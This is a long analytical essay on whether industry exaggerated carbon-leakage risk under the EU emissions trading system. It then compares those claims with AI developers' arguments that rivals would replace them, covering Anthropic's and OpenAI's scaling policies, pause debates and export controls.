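The largest estimate comes from a later CE Delft study. Carbon Market Watch's *The Phantom Leakage* summarised it as showing that companies in 18 European countries and the United Kingdom made up to €50 billion from the EU ETS between 2008 and 2019. Steel, cement, petrochemicals and oil refining gained the most. The €50 billion is an upper figure because the total depends on how much of the carbon cost companies passed on. Carbon Market Watch wanted an end to free allocation, so it had as much interest in a high figure as Cembureau had in a low one.

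Industrial companies' surplus allowances are easier to count. They had reached about 1 billion by the end of 2012, worth around €5 billion at the low prices that followed. Carbon Market Watch took this figure from a study for the Commission, which found no evidence of leakage between 2005 and 2012 and concluded that the system had been more of a benefit than a cost to energy-intensive industries. The companies kept their surplus whether or not their customers had paid higher prices.

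### The steelmakers' campaign in 2026

The price is now high, the free allowances for steel and cement have started to shrink, and the EU is revising the system again. In June 2026 four of Europe's largest steel and chemical companies asked for an immediate halt to the system's rollout, arguing that it "no longer reflects current global realities" (Makuch, 2026, *Steel and chemicals giants demand freeze to EU’s flagship climate policy*). About 40 industrial groups signed a letter to EU leaders, according to finanzen.at's *Stahlhersteller fordern Reform des EU-Emissionshandelssystems* (2026).

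ArcelorMittal (2026), thyssenkrupp Steel and voestalpine make about 60% of the EU's iron ore-based steel. In a joint statement on 17 June, they said they expected the cost of making steel in the EU to rise by about 50% by the early 2030s. They estimated that without reform, steel-intensive manufacturing could shrink by 30–40%, putting up to 5 million jobs at risk. They wanted carbon costs held at their current level until clean electricity, hydrogen and carbon capture became affordable.

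The steelmakers' forecast of a 50% increase depends partly on a much higher carbon price than today's. At July's allowance price of about €79, buying every allowance would add about €185 to the cost of a tonne of blast-furnace steel, or 30% of January's import price of around €610. Direct carbon costs alone would produce a 50% increase only at an allowance price of about €130, or somewhat less if production costs are well below €610. The falling cap could push the price that high.

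The jobs estimate concerns the steel industry's customers. The border charge covers steel but few of the goods made from it, so a foreign factory can use cheap steel and sell the finished product in Europe. This gap matters much more for some products than others. If steel became €300 a tonne more expensive, a car containing one tonne of it would cost about €300 more to make, a small part of its price. But a company that makes screws or steel beams could lose most of its orders.

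Other steelmakers publicly disagreed. On 1 July SSAB, Salzgitter, Outokumpu and three companies from Germany's Saarland asked the EU to keep the carbon price signal and the existing timetable for ending free allowances. They blamed most of the industry's trouble on expensive electricity, poor infrastructure and global overcapacity, according to *European steelmakers urge EU to preserve ETS* (Kefeli, 2026). They stand to gain from a high carbon price because they are investing more than €10 billion in low-emission production. But they agreed with the first group that the border charge should protect exports and cover more finished goods.

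The division lasted into the autumn. At a conference in Brussels on 10 November, some producers said they had invested heavily because they trusted the carbon price (Silva 2026, *Steelmakers call for predictable ETS*).

### What the EU has proposed and granted

The Commission published its proposal on 17 July, partly in response to pressure from industry and from governments including Italy and Poland, according to Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026). The cap now falls by 4.3% a year. The proposal would slow this to about 3.7% a year from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036.

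Extending free allocation to 2038 would give steel, cement and the other sectors under the border charge a 15% share between 2034 and 2037, according to CemNet's *European Commission proposes a more pragmatic ETS*. At €79 an allowance, this would be worth about €28 per tonne of steel to a blast furnace that used to receive all its allowances free. This is much less than steelmakers requested, because their carbon costs would keep rising until 2034.

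From 2031 companies would also have to invest the full value of their free allowances in cutting emissions in Europe, according to Linklaters' *EU ETS Commission publishes proposal for the revised Emissions Trading System*. They would receive 80% of the allowances in advance and the rest after making the investments. ICAP reported that companies moving production out of the EU would have to return allowances. Earlier rules protected companies that said they might leave but did not require them to promise to stay, although a plant that closed usually lost its future allocation. Ten governments, including Poland's and Italy's, opposed parts of the package that week, including these conditions.

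Negotiators have already agreed on a smaller measure. In June the Commission updated the heat and fuel benchmarks, which set free allocation for industrial processes that have no product benchmark. Companies stood to lose free allowances under the update, and governments approved it only after the Commission had promised to provide more, according to *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions* (Makuch, 2026). In July the Commission proposed 88 million extra free allowances for 2026 to 2030.

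On 12 November negotiators for the governments and the Parliament raised this to about 121 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*. They set aside 5 million of these for the most exposed sectors. Another 28 million were allowances the EU had withheld because plants had not met conditions such as energy audits. At July's price, the package is worth about €9.5 billion. Clinker has its own benchmark, so cement makers should gain less from this deal than from the extension to 2038.

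Negotiators also agreed in October to cancel fewer surplus allowances. The EU keeps them in a reserve and cancels any above 400 million, a limit the deal would raise to 700 million, according to Kefeli (2026), in *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold*. The Commission had proposed suspending the cancellations indefinitely. The governments and the Parliament still have to approve both deals formally, and Reuters expected negotiations on the main proposal to take about a year from July.

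## Did industry exaggerate?

Industry had a strong incentive to exaggerate, and the best evidence suggests that its public forecasts of relocation risk were too high for most firms. It is much harder to show that companies knew this. Lobbying probably had little effect on the academic forecasts but more on the studies industry commissioned and the rules for free allowances.

### What a company gained by claiming more

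A government that wants to keep a factory needs to know whether the factory would really leave. In the model in *Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk* (Martin, Muûls and colleagues, 2014), a company moves if its profit at home is lower than its profit abroad minus the cost of moving. The government can work out the profit at home, but only the company knows the other two numbers.

Suppose a glassmaker that buys all its allowances would earn €10 million a year in Europe and €14 million abroad. Moving would cost it the equivalent of €6 million a year, so it would stay. If it tells the government that moving would cost only €3 million a year, it appears to be €1 million a year better off abroad. A government that believes this will offer at least €1 million a year in free allowances, and officials cannot easily check the €3 million figure.

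A plant with a benchmark allocation of 100,000 allowances a year received 20,000 more free allowances in 2013 if it was on the carbon leakage list, and 70,000 more in 2020. Over the eight years of phase 3, the difference was 360,000 allowances, worth €3.6 million at €10 each. Companies that had predicted they would leave kept their allowances if they stayed.

Martin and colleagues mention another motive. Companies that exaggerate their costs may also persuade lawmakers to loosen the cap.

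### Asking the managers

To find out what companies really expected, Martin and colleagues had interviewers telephone plant managers at 761 manufacturing firms in Belgium, France, Germany, Hungary, Poland and Britain between August and November 2009. Of these firms, 446 were in the EU ETS.

The researchers used a method that the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen had developed to reduce bias in surveys. Graduate students called production sites rather than head offices and asked for the manager who knew most about climate policy. They interviewed the manager for about 45 minutes, asking open questions, and scored the answers using written examples. The managers didn't know they were being scored, and the students knew nothing about the firm except its contact details. In some interviews a second person listened in and scored the answers separately.

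The interviewers' main question to managers was whether carbon pricing would force them to outsource part of their site's production or close the site. A score of 1 meant no harm, 3 meant losing at least 10% of production or jobs, and 5 meant closure. The average was 1.87 overall and 2.14 for firms in the EU ETS. The average score was well below 3 in all six countries and most industries. Glass, fuels, iron and steel, and other mineral products had the highest scores, and cement also ranked high after adjusting for who took part in each interview and when. No industry's average firm expected to close and leave Europe.

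These answers are far from the Boston Consulting Group's forecast, a year earlier, that 80% of EU clinker production would move abroad. The two are not directly comparable, because the consultants assumed a carbon price of €25 and no free allowances, while the main interview question named no price. Allowances cost less than €25 by late 2009, so managers may have been imagining a milder policy.

Some managers may also have assumed they would keep getting free allowances, which would make their answers too optimistic. According to the published article, interviewers did not explicitly rule this out when they first asked the question. The working-paper version, *Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk* (Martin, Muûls and colleagues, 2013), describes a follow-up question that told managers to assume they would pay for every allowance. Interviewers could then correct an earlier answer that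 didn't fit the new one.

The EU had published its criteria for free allowances four months before the interviews began. If managers were counting on the allowances, scores should have dropped sharply in sectors that just met the criteria, but the study found no significant change there. This test is limited because the official list of sectors did not appear until December 2009, and the working paper notes that firms could hardly have predicted with certainty whether they would be on it. Managers on both sides of the threshold might have expected free allowances, in which case scores would not have dropped sharply at the threshold.

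Other biases could have made the scores too high. Managers who thought their answers might reach policymakers had a reason to sound worried. The European Climate Foundation, which supports stronger climate policy, partly funded the interviews, but the interviewers could not favour particular firms.

The authors also used more than 460,000 annual firm employment records to check whether the scores matched how firms had behaved when energy became more expensive at home than abroad. When the gap in energy prices doubled, employment was 4.6% higher in sectors with low scores and about 2.7% higher in sectors with high scores. This suggests that managers in the right sectors were worried, but it doesn't show whether they were worried enough, because employment did not fall in either group.

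Another weakness of the method is that head offices usually decide which plants to close, but the interviewers called production sites to avoid prepared answers from head office. A plant manager may be more honest about the risk than a company lobbyist but know less about it.

### Which firms should get free allowances?

Most firms expected to lose little, but a minority expected to lose a lot. Martin and colleagues worked out how a government could protect this minority without paying everyone. Their rule is to give each allowance to the firm where it does most to reduce the expected damage:

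expected damage = chance of leaving × jobs (or emissions) at the firm

To estimate how much free allowances would help, the researchers asked managers how their answers would change if the firm got free allowances for 80% of its emissions. They then converted the scores into probabilities. A score of 1 became a 1% chance of leaving, 2 became 5%, 3 became 10%, 4 became 55% and 5 became 99%.

The table applies this conversion to three invented plants with 1,000 jobs each.

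| Plant | Chance of leaving with no free allowances | Chance with 80% free | Expected jobs saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| B | 55% | 5% | 500 |
| C | 1% | 1% | 0 |

Plant A is the most likely to leave, but allowances would be wasted on it because it would leave even with them. They would also be wasted on plant C, which would stay without them. Plant B should get them because they could change its decision. If all three plants belong to a sector on the carbon leakage list, the EU's rules protect all of them.

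Most of the managers interviewed said, like those at firms A and C, that free allowances would not change their decision. So the EU was paying many firms that would have behaved the same way without the money. The published estimates compare the EU's rules with the best possible distribution of the same number of free allowances.

| | Phase 2 rules | Phase 3 rules | Best distribution of phase 3 allowances |
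|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs at risk | 4.2% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Emissions at risk | 15.7% | 22.8% | 13.2% |

The EU's phase 3 rules gave away enough free allowances to cover about 52% of the firms' emissions. According to the same paper, with the best distribution, allowances for 13% of emissions would have kept the emissions risk the same, and allowances for 1.6% would have kept the jobs risk the same. Allowing for sampling error, the upper limits are about 22% and 7%.

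A few big emitters with high scores can account for much of the emissions at risk, even though the average manager expected little harm. The percentage of emissions at risk is more than three times the percentage of jobs, so the firms most likely to leave must emit unusually large amounts for their size. The conversion from scores to probabilities also matters, because moving from a score of 3 to 4 raises the assumed chance of leaving from 10% to 55%. Industry's warnings may have been reasonable for these big emitters.

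The 22.8% is a share of all the emissions at the firms studied, so it is not a leakage rate, which is a share of the emissions that the policy cuts. The figure also depends on the assumption that when a firm leaves, all its emissions reappear abroad. In practice, customers might buy less, or another European plant might take over some of the production.

A government would find it hard to apply the best distribution because it depends on what managers say, and managers would have a reason to lie once their answers determined how many allowances their companies got. A simpler rule based on past emissions and number of employees, which a government can check, reduced the jobs at risk from 6.9% to 4.6%. But none of the simple rules tested significantly reduced the emissions at risk, which was the official reason for free allowances. So part of the waste arose because companies knew things the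 government could not check, and a better formula would not have removed it.

In an early working paper, Martin, Muûls and colleagues estimated overcompensation at about €6.7 billion a year and claimed that a better distribution would cut the risk of job losses by two thirds. The published version claims a cut of more than half and gives no total in euros.

The 2013 version also tested the criteria for the carbon leakage list. Managers in carbon-intensive sectors reported more risk, but managers in sectors that traded heavily with the rest of the world did not. Yet most sectors on the list qualified through trade alone. If the EU had stopped protecting sectors that carbon costs barely affected, it could have auctioned about 100 million more allowances a year. Martin and colleagues estimated that these would be worth €0.5 billion at an allowance price of €5, or €3 billion at €30. Managers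 in sectors that traded more with developing countries such as China did report more risk, so foreign competition was a concern for some firms.

### The steelmakers

Okereke and McDaniels (2012) make a more direct accusation in *To what extent are EU steel companies susceptible to competitive loss*, arguing that the three largest steelmakers in the EU strategically exaggerated their vulnerability. These were ArcelorMittal, ThyssenKrupp and Corus, a company with large mills in Britain and the Netherlands. The researchers used interviews, case studies and public data to examine two of the companies' main arguments, that they had few ways left to cut emissions and that they could not pass carbon costs on to customers.

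Both arguments make leakage look more likely. A mill that can't cut its emissions has to pay for all of them, and if it can't raise its prices either, it loses money on each tonne of steel or stops making it. Okereke and McDaniels found that the arguments only partly justified special treatment, and that the steel sector had received more free allowances than it needed. They attribute the companies' success partly to regulators' lack of information. Estimates of the cost of cutting emissions often came from the firms themselves.

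The weakness of an argument doesn't show that the people making it knew it was weak. Internal estimates lower than the public ones would be much stronger evidence of deliberate exaggeration. The argument about cutting emissions also looks better now than it did in 2012, since high costs have led companies to put most low-carbon steel projects in Europe on hold.

When the price of allowances collapsed in April 2006, investors' reaction did not match the companies' claims. If carbon costs had been hurting firms, their shares should have risen. Instead, Bushnell, Chong and Mansur, cited by Martin and colleagues, found that shares in EU ETS companies fell significantly, particularly in industries that use a lot of carbon or electricity. Bushnell and his co-authors argue that some firms were profiting from the regulation. These firms held free allowances, which lost value when the price fell,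 so their share prices are poor evidence of how full auctioning would affect them.

### A threat that nobody could rule out

In 2016 and 2017 the sociologists Ehrenstein and Neyland interviewed officials, economists, campaigners and lobbyists in Brussels, Paris and London about free allowances. Their paper, *Economic under-determination* (2021), concludes that the threat to competitiveness "can neither be established, nor dismissed". Fears of leakage are about the future, so evidence that leakage has not happened can't prove that it never will. Politicians also worry constantly about competitiveness, because no economy seems competitive enough.

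They compare this with the organised denial of climate change in the United States, where powerful groups deliberately spread doubt. They think the comparison is incomplete, because the uncertainty about leakage is real and more research may not remove it.

Still, lobbyists made use of the uncertainty. One economist who had modelled leakage before phase 3 told Ehrenstein and Neyland that the models were meant to show how different allocation rules would change the outcome, not to predict leakage rates. Industry associations saw that high rates could help them lobby. The Boston Consulting Group's report for Cembureau included a map of the EU with the most vulnerable areas in red.

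When later studies found no leakage, industry lobbyists started to talk about investment leakage. They presented a survey in which most executives expected higher allowance prices to reduce their investment in Europe. Ehrenstein and Neyland point out that this made the claim harder to refute, because investment depends on what executives believe about the future.

That is a fair criticism of the survey, but the industry's concern about investment had some basis. Researchers can measure investment abroad, and the evidence of leakage is stronger for investment than for goods trade.

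Companies could keep their allowances without winning the argument about evidence. For phase 4, the European Commission proposed four levels of risk, so that only the most exposed industries would get full protection. In February 2017 the European Parliament voted to keep a single category of sectors at risk. An environmental campaigner who had lobbied against the steel industry told Ehrenstein and Neyland that the industry had sent out a letter five days before the vote and formed an alliance with trade unions in Saarland, a German steel region. The final rules kept a single threshold.

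### Regulators overestimate too

Governments often overestimate the cost of regulation even when they have no reason to exaggerate it. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared cost forecasts for 28 rules, mostly American, with later assessments. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3.

The total cost of a rule is the cost of each unit of pollution cut (or accident prevented) multiplied by the number of units. Suppose an agency forecasts that a rule will cut 100 tonnes of pollution at $10 a tonne, for a total of $1,000. If some firms ignore the rule and it cuts only 70 tonnes, the total is $700, even though the $10 forecast was right. Errors of this kind were common. Forecasts of the unit cost of rules from the US environmental and workplace safety agencies were too low about as often as they were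 too high.

By contrast, forecasters consistently overestimated the unit costs of rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, partly because they didn't foresee new technology. This is relevant to the EU ETS, which also lets firms choose how to cut emissions.

The best-known example is the American market in sulphur dioxide permits, which opened in 1995 and was meant to reduce acid rain. Early government forecasts put the price at several hundred dollars a ton, and some people in the industry warned of $1,000 or more. In the late 1990s permits mostly sold for less than about $200. Switching to low-sulphur coal had cost power companies less than expected, partly because competition between railways had made it cheaper to transport the coal from Wyoming. Equipment for removing sulphur from smoke had also improved.

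Government forecasters had no permits to gain, so their error was probably honest. The same unexpected changes would have made an honest industry forecast too high as well. Self-interest becomes a more plausible explanation when an industry's forecast is much higher than the government's, but the comparison is imperfect because regulators often rely on firms for cost data, as they did with steel.

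EU officials made a similar mistake when they assumed a €30 carbon price for the carbon leakage list, and they had no allowances to gain either.

### Dishonesty, pessimism or selection?

The evidence that companies deliberately inflated their claims is mostly indirect. They had a motive, regulators couldn't check the numbers, and managers were much less worried in private than industry associations were in public. But the managers and the associations may have been describing different policies, and nobody has produced documents showing that a company disbelieved its own forecast.

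Companies may also have been sincerely pessimistic. An executive who compares only production costs may overestimate how much of the market importers could take. Governments made similar overestimates, which shows that people can make such errors without a motive to exaggerate. But pessimism doesn't explain the interviews very well, since most managers were fairly calm about carbon pricing.

Lobbyists could have misled lawmakers without lying by showing them the worst cases. Suppose an association has ten cement plants of equal size. Nine expect to lose 2% of their output, and one, on the coast, expects to close. The average loss is about 12%, but the association will probably invite lawmakers to visit the coastal plant, where the manager can truthfully say that it expects to close.

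The EU's procedure encouraged this kind of selection. If a sector as a whole did not qualify, its industry could ask officials to assess a single product. According to Ehrenstein and Neyland, frozen potato products such as chips got onto the list this way, although potato processing as a whole did not. Companies therefore had a reason to put forward only their most exposed products.

Lobbyists can also choose which forecasts to quote, for example by presenting an upper bound as a prediction. Lawmakers would then hear mostly the highest numbers, even if every economist had been careful. Of the three explanations, this selection fits the evidence best because it can explain why managers were calm while public claims were alarming. There may also have been some deliberate exaggeration.

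Any exaggeration by industry explains little of the gap between the average academic forecast of 27% leakage and the near-zero findings for trade in manufactured goods. The 27% comes only from journal articles, and academic modellers had no allowances to gain or lose. Firms could still have influenced the results through the cost data they supplied, but the modellers' own choices about trade, fuel prices and auctioning had large effects on the forecasts.

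Lobbying is a better explanation for the most extreme studies of single industries, such as the Boston Consulting Group's on cement. But it can't fully explain even those, because Vivid Economics also forecast heavy losses for cement when it was working for the British government. Extreme assumptions can produce extreme forecasts regardless of who funds the study.

Exaggeration probably had its largest effect on the allocation rules. If the interviews are roughly accurate, the EU gave away about four times as many allowances in phase 3 as it needed to hold the emissions risk constant. The causes included lobbying, the trade criterion and the difficulty of telling which firms would leave.

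## What do AI developers say about being replaced, and what do they gain by it?

AI developers talk mostly about their competitors, who they say would carry on if one company stopped, whereas cement companies told lawmakers what they themselves would do if they had to pay for carbon. AI developers have almost never quantified their claim, but they have used it to justify founding a safety-minded lab, to argue that no lab should pause alone, to reserve the right to loosen safeguards after a rival has released something dangerous, and to oppose laws.

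### Building AI because others will

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. They expected advanced AI to be dangerous, and Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why they build it anyway. Some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models, so safety researchers need to work on frontier models, the most capable in existence. Using another company's product isn't enough, because they have to look inside a model and retrain it.

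This argument justifies building frontier models only if someone else would build them anyway. Anthropic mostly implied that premise in 2023, when it wrote that it might prefer the transition to take centuries but had to prepare for the outcomes it expected. A forum commenter, kouteiheika, quoted a more direct version and attributed it to Anthropic. In that text, the company bets that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to less careful developers.

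For cement, leakage was the replacement rate multiplied by the harm ratio, and the same arithmetic applies here. Suppose that without Anthropic, other labs would have supplied 80% of what it added to AI capabilities. Counting only the harm its models do, the world is safer with Anthropic if those labs' models are more than 1.25 times as harmful as Anthropic's. At a 50% replacement rate, they would have to be more than twice as harmful. Anthropic has not published a figure for either the replacement rate or the harm ratio.

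Anthropic also claims a benefit similar to the spread of clean technology in the carbon case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says the company can make overall AI risk lower than if it didn't exist, because other labs copy its safety work. He calls this the "Race to the Top". He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

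Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If rivals would have done everything Anthropic did, and just as soon, its lead could not have made anyone go faster. His statement therefore implies that the replacement rate is below 100%, or at least that replacement takes time.

Critics focus on this concession. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the strategy encourages others to race and that a lab in second place can still pull the rest of the industry up. Amodei partly agrees in a footnote, saying that the Race to the Top works less powerfully for a company that isn't leading. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. The company later released Claude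 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier.

Anthropic's early conduct fits the more cautious reading. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for research, and began releasing it only after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. That decision also rested on a replacement claim, that a release does less harm when the public can already get something similar.

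### Why one lab won't promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

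Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped the company's unilateral commitment to pause. The company explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators.

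Like an ex ante leakage estimate, this claim is a forecast. Anthropic writes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for. It does not name a rival, say how soon rivals would catch up, or estimate how much of the withheld work they would do.

The new policy still includes promises to delay, but they depend on the competition. They apply if Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches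 them.

Neither promise covers what is probably the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic can proceed by arguing that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other companies' systems already pose, which it calls a marginal risk analysis. If it relies on this analysis while judging the industry's overall risk to be high, it must publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to seek regulation. If the analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, must approve it.

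In April, after readers asked for clarity, Anthropic (2026) added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that was appropriate. The July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Amodei came closest to giving a number that November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a hostile news article, reports his view that the gap between the leading American labs is seldom more than a few months, and that Chinese models usually trail them by no more than six to twelve months. If "a few months" means three, a lab that stopped entirely would typically lose its lead within three months, while the American labs together could stop for two to four times as long before Chinese developers caught up. These figures measure how quickly rivals catch up, but not how many of the rivals' advances depend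 on having a leader to copy.

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Anthropic made this delay alone, nine months after saying it could not promise to pause alone. The two positions are compatible, because a promise binds a company even when a rival is about to overtake it and a voluntary delay doesn't. But the delay shows that Anthropic didn't believe every delay would be pointless.

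### Loosening safeguards after a rival's release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's set of rules for dangerous capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

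Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon afterwards. The clause is more careful than Anthropic's argument about pausing in one respect. OpenAI would act only after a rival had released the dangerous system, so the speed of replacement wouldn't matter.

The weak point is the condition about overall risk. Suppose a rival's model gives dangerous help to 1,000 people. OpenAI relaxes its safeguards, and 200 people get such help from its model, 150 of whom would otherwise have used the rival's. The replacement rate is 75%, and the number of people getting dangerous help rises by 50, or 5%. OpenAI has not said whether 5% would be a meaningful increase, or how it would find out how many of the 200 would otherwise have used the rival's model.

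Other companies have made similar arguments. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that its protections would work for society only if all relevant organisations provided similar ones. Meta's framework, published the same month, reserved its highest risk category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a comparable model elsewhere could lower the assessed risk.

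Safeguards cost money, so developers have an incentive to use such clauses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that new monitoring added about 20% to OpenAI's computing costs. The company had begun rewriting the framework after its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, came close to the critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

### Rules that would drive work abroad

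The claim closest to the cement industry's is that regulation would make developers leave. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state, but he didn't estimate how many. After lawmakers amended it, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

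Wiener replied that moving would not help, because the bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. The EU's border charge treats imported steel in a similar way. A rule that applies to everyone who sells in a market gives a developer little reason to move its staff, but may give it a reason to stop selling there. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, threatened to do this in May 2023, when he told reporters in London that OpenAI might cease operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Days later he said it had no plans to leave.

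Chip makers argue that if the United States stops them selling to China, Chinese suppliers will fill the gap. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called American export controls a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. This is the only figure among these claims that describes actual replacement, but it doesn't give the replacement rate, which is the share of Nvidia's lost sales that other suppliers picked up. If the Chinese market stayed at 100 chips, Nvidia's sales fell from 95 to 50 and other suppliers replaced all of the lost sales. If the controls shrank the market from 100 chips to 60, Nvidia's sales fell from 95 to 30 while other suppliers' sales rose from 5 to 30, so they replaced 25 of the 65 lost sales, or 38%.

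Amodei, by contrast, wants the United States to keep the controls while it seeks a safety agreement with China. Nvidia makes money selling chips to China, and Anthropic benefits if Chinese competitors have fewer of them, so each company's view of how easily American chips can be replaced matches its interest.

President Trump makes the same argument about the United States. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), a Greek trade-press report, he has rejected calls to slow AI development because it would let China get ahead.

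| Claim | What others would supply | Who would supply it | How fast | Number given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful lab should build because others will | Frontier models, with less attention to safety | Less careful labs | Not stated | None |
| Pausing alone would not help | The progress the lab gave up | Developers with the weakest protections | Within a few months in the US and 6–12 in China, on Amodei's later figures | Size of the lead only |
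| Safeguards may change after a rival's release | Dangerous help to users | Any other frontier developer | Already, by the terms of the clause | None |
| Rules will drive work away | Research, services and chips | Other states and countries | Years, for chips | Nvidia's share in China |

### How the incentives compare with the permit case

A company seeking free allowances knew how much profit it could make abroad and what moving there would cost, but officials didn't. An AI developer that says rivals would replace it is making a claim about other companies, which know more about themselves than it does. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of its competitive scenarios applies. What it knows privately is how far ahead it is and what its unreleased models can do. Outsiders can therefore test a replacement claim by asking the rivals whether they would continue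 developing AI, whereas they had no similar way to check a cement company's moving costs.

In the autumn of 2026, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all backed Amodei's September call to slow down. Their support was encouraging, but a promise to slow down means little until a company acts on it. Google then released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

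The reward for AI developers also differs from the one for industrial sectors. A sector that persuaded the European Commission it was at risk of carbon leakage received emissions allowances with a market price. No government pays an AI developer for being replaceable, and in most places the developer needs nobody's permission to train its next model. The claim gives the developer an answer to staff, recruits and critics who ask why it is building something it calls dangerous. Under Anthropic's policy, the claim can also help justify going ahead with a risky model.

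UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the largest share offering in history. Investors bought shares in a business, so the money wasn't a payment for the replacement claim in the way that allowances were a payment for leakage claims. But the shares would be worth much less if Anthropic concluded that it should stop developing AI.

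In *Anthropic*, a set of published notes on the company's 2023 essay, Matuschak complains that the essay has no real discussion of the incentives of founders, funders or employees, who would all face strong pressure to accelerate. Matuschak argues that if Anthropic expects to resist that pressure, it needs to explain how. The essay does acknowledge in one sentence that the company may be "biased by our work on AI development", but that sentence is about its forecasts of progress, not its decision to build.

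In both cases, who loses depends on whether the estimate is too high or too low. Governments lost auction revenue when officials overestimated leakage, and factories would have lost business if officials had underestimated it. If a lab overestimates how readily rivals would replace it and carries on, it adds to a risk that everyone bears, but if it underestimates this and pauses, it loses revenue, its lead and some of its safety research. The company bears most of the harm from the second error and only a little from the first, so even honest managers would tend to favour continuing.

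Amodei wants companies to stay liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they have complied with AI regulations, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on his essay. This would shift part of the cost back to the companies, but only for harms that leave someone able to sue.

Anthropic has promised more checking after the fact than the cement association did. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. If a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that matters, an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company sees the fuller version and comments publicly. Reviewers can judge whether the company's reasoning about competitors is sound, but they can't observe what would have happened if it had paused. Its claim that rivals would replace it therefore can't be tested as the leakage forecasts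 eventually were, with trade data. The annual outside review of the policy covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

### When developers ask for limits

Cement companies cited leakage to argue for an exemption from a rule, while the largest AI developers have increasingly cited the risk that rivals would replace them to argue for a rule that covers everyone. Some labs backed the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked companies to give independent evaluators access similar to employees', democratic governments to work with industry on the pace of AI, and the United States to seek coordination with China.

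OpenAI's position has moved in the same direction. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that at a staff meeting that month Altman discussed a voluntary pause alongside rival labs, though agreement might be difficult. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that the company asked for global standards, partly to solve collective action problems. According to InfoCom, OpenAI also reportedly supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require American labs to submit new models to independent evaluators.

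Amodei's November essay went further. He asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. Anthropic's trial version of the wait lasts 14 days and exempts safety research. The difference in length roughly fits his figures on leads. A 90-day wait could cost one American lab its whole lead over the others if the others didn't wait too, but would use up at most half of the country's lead over China.

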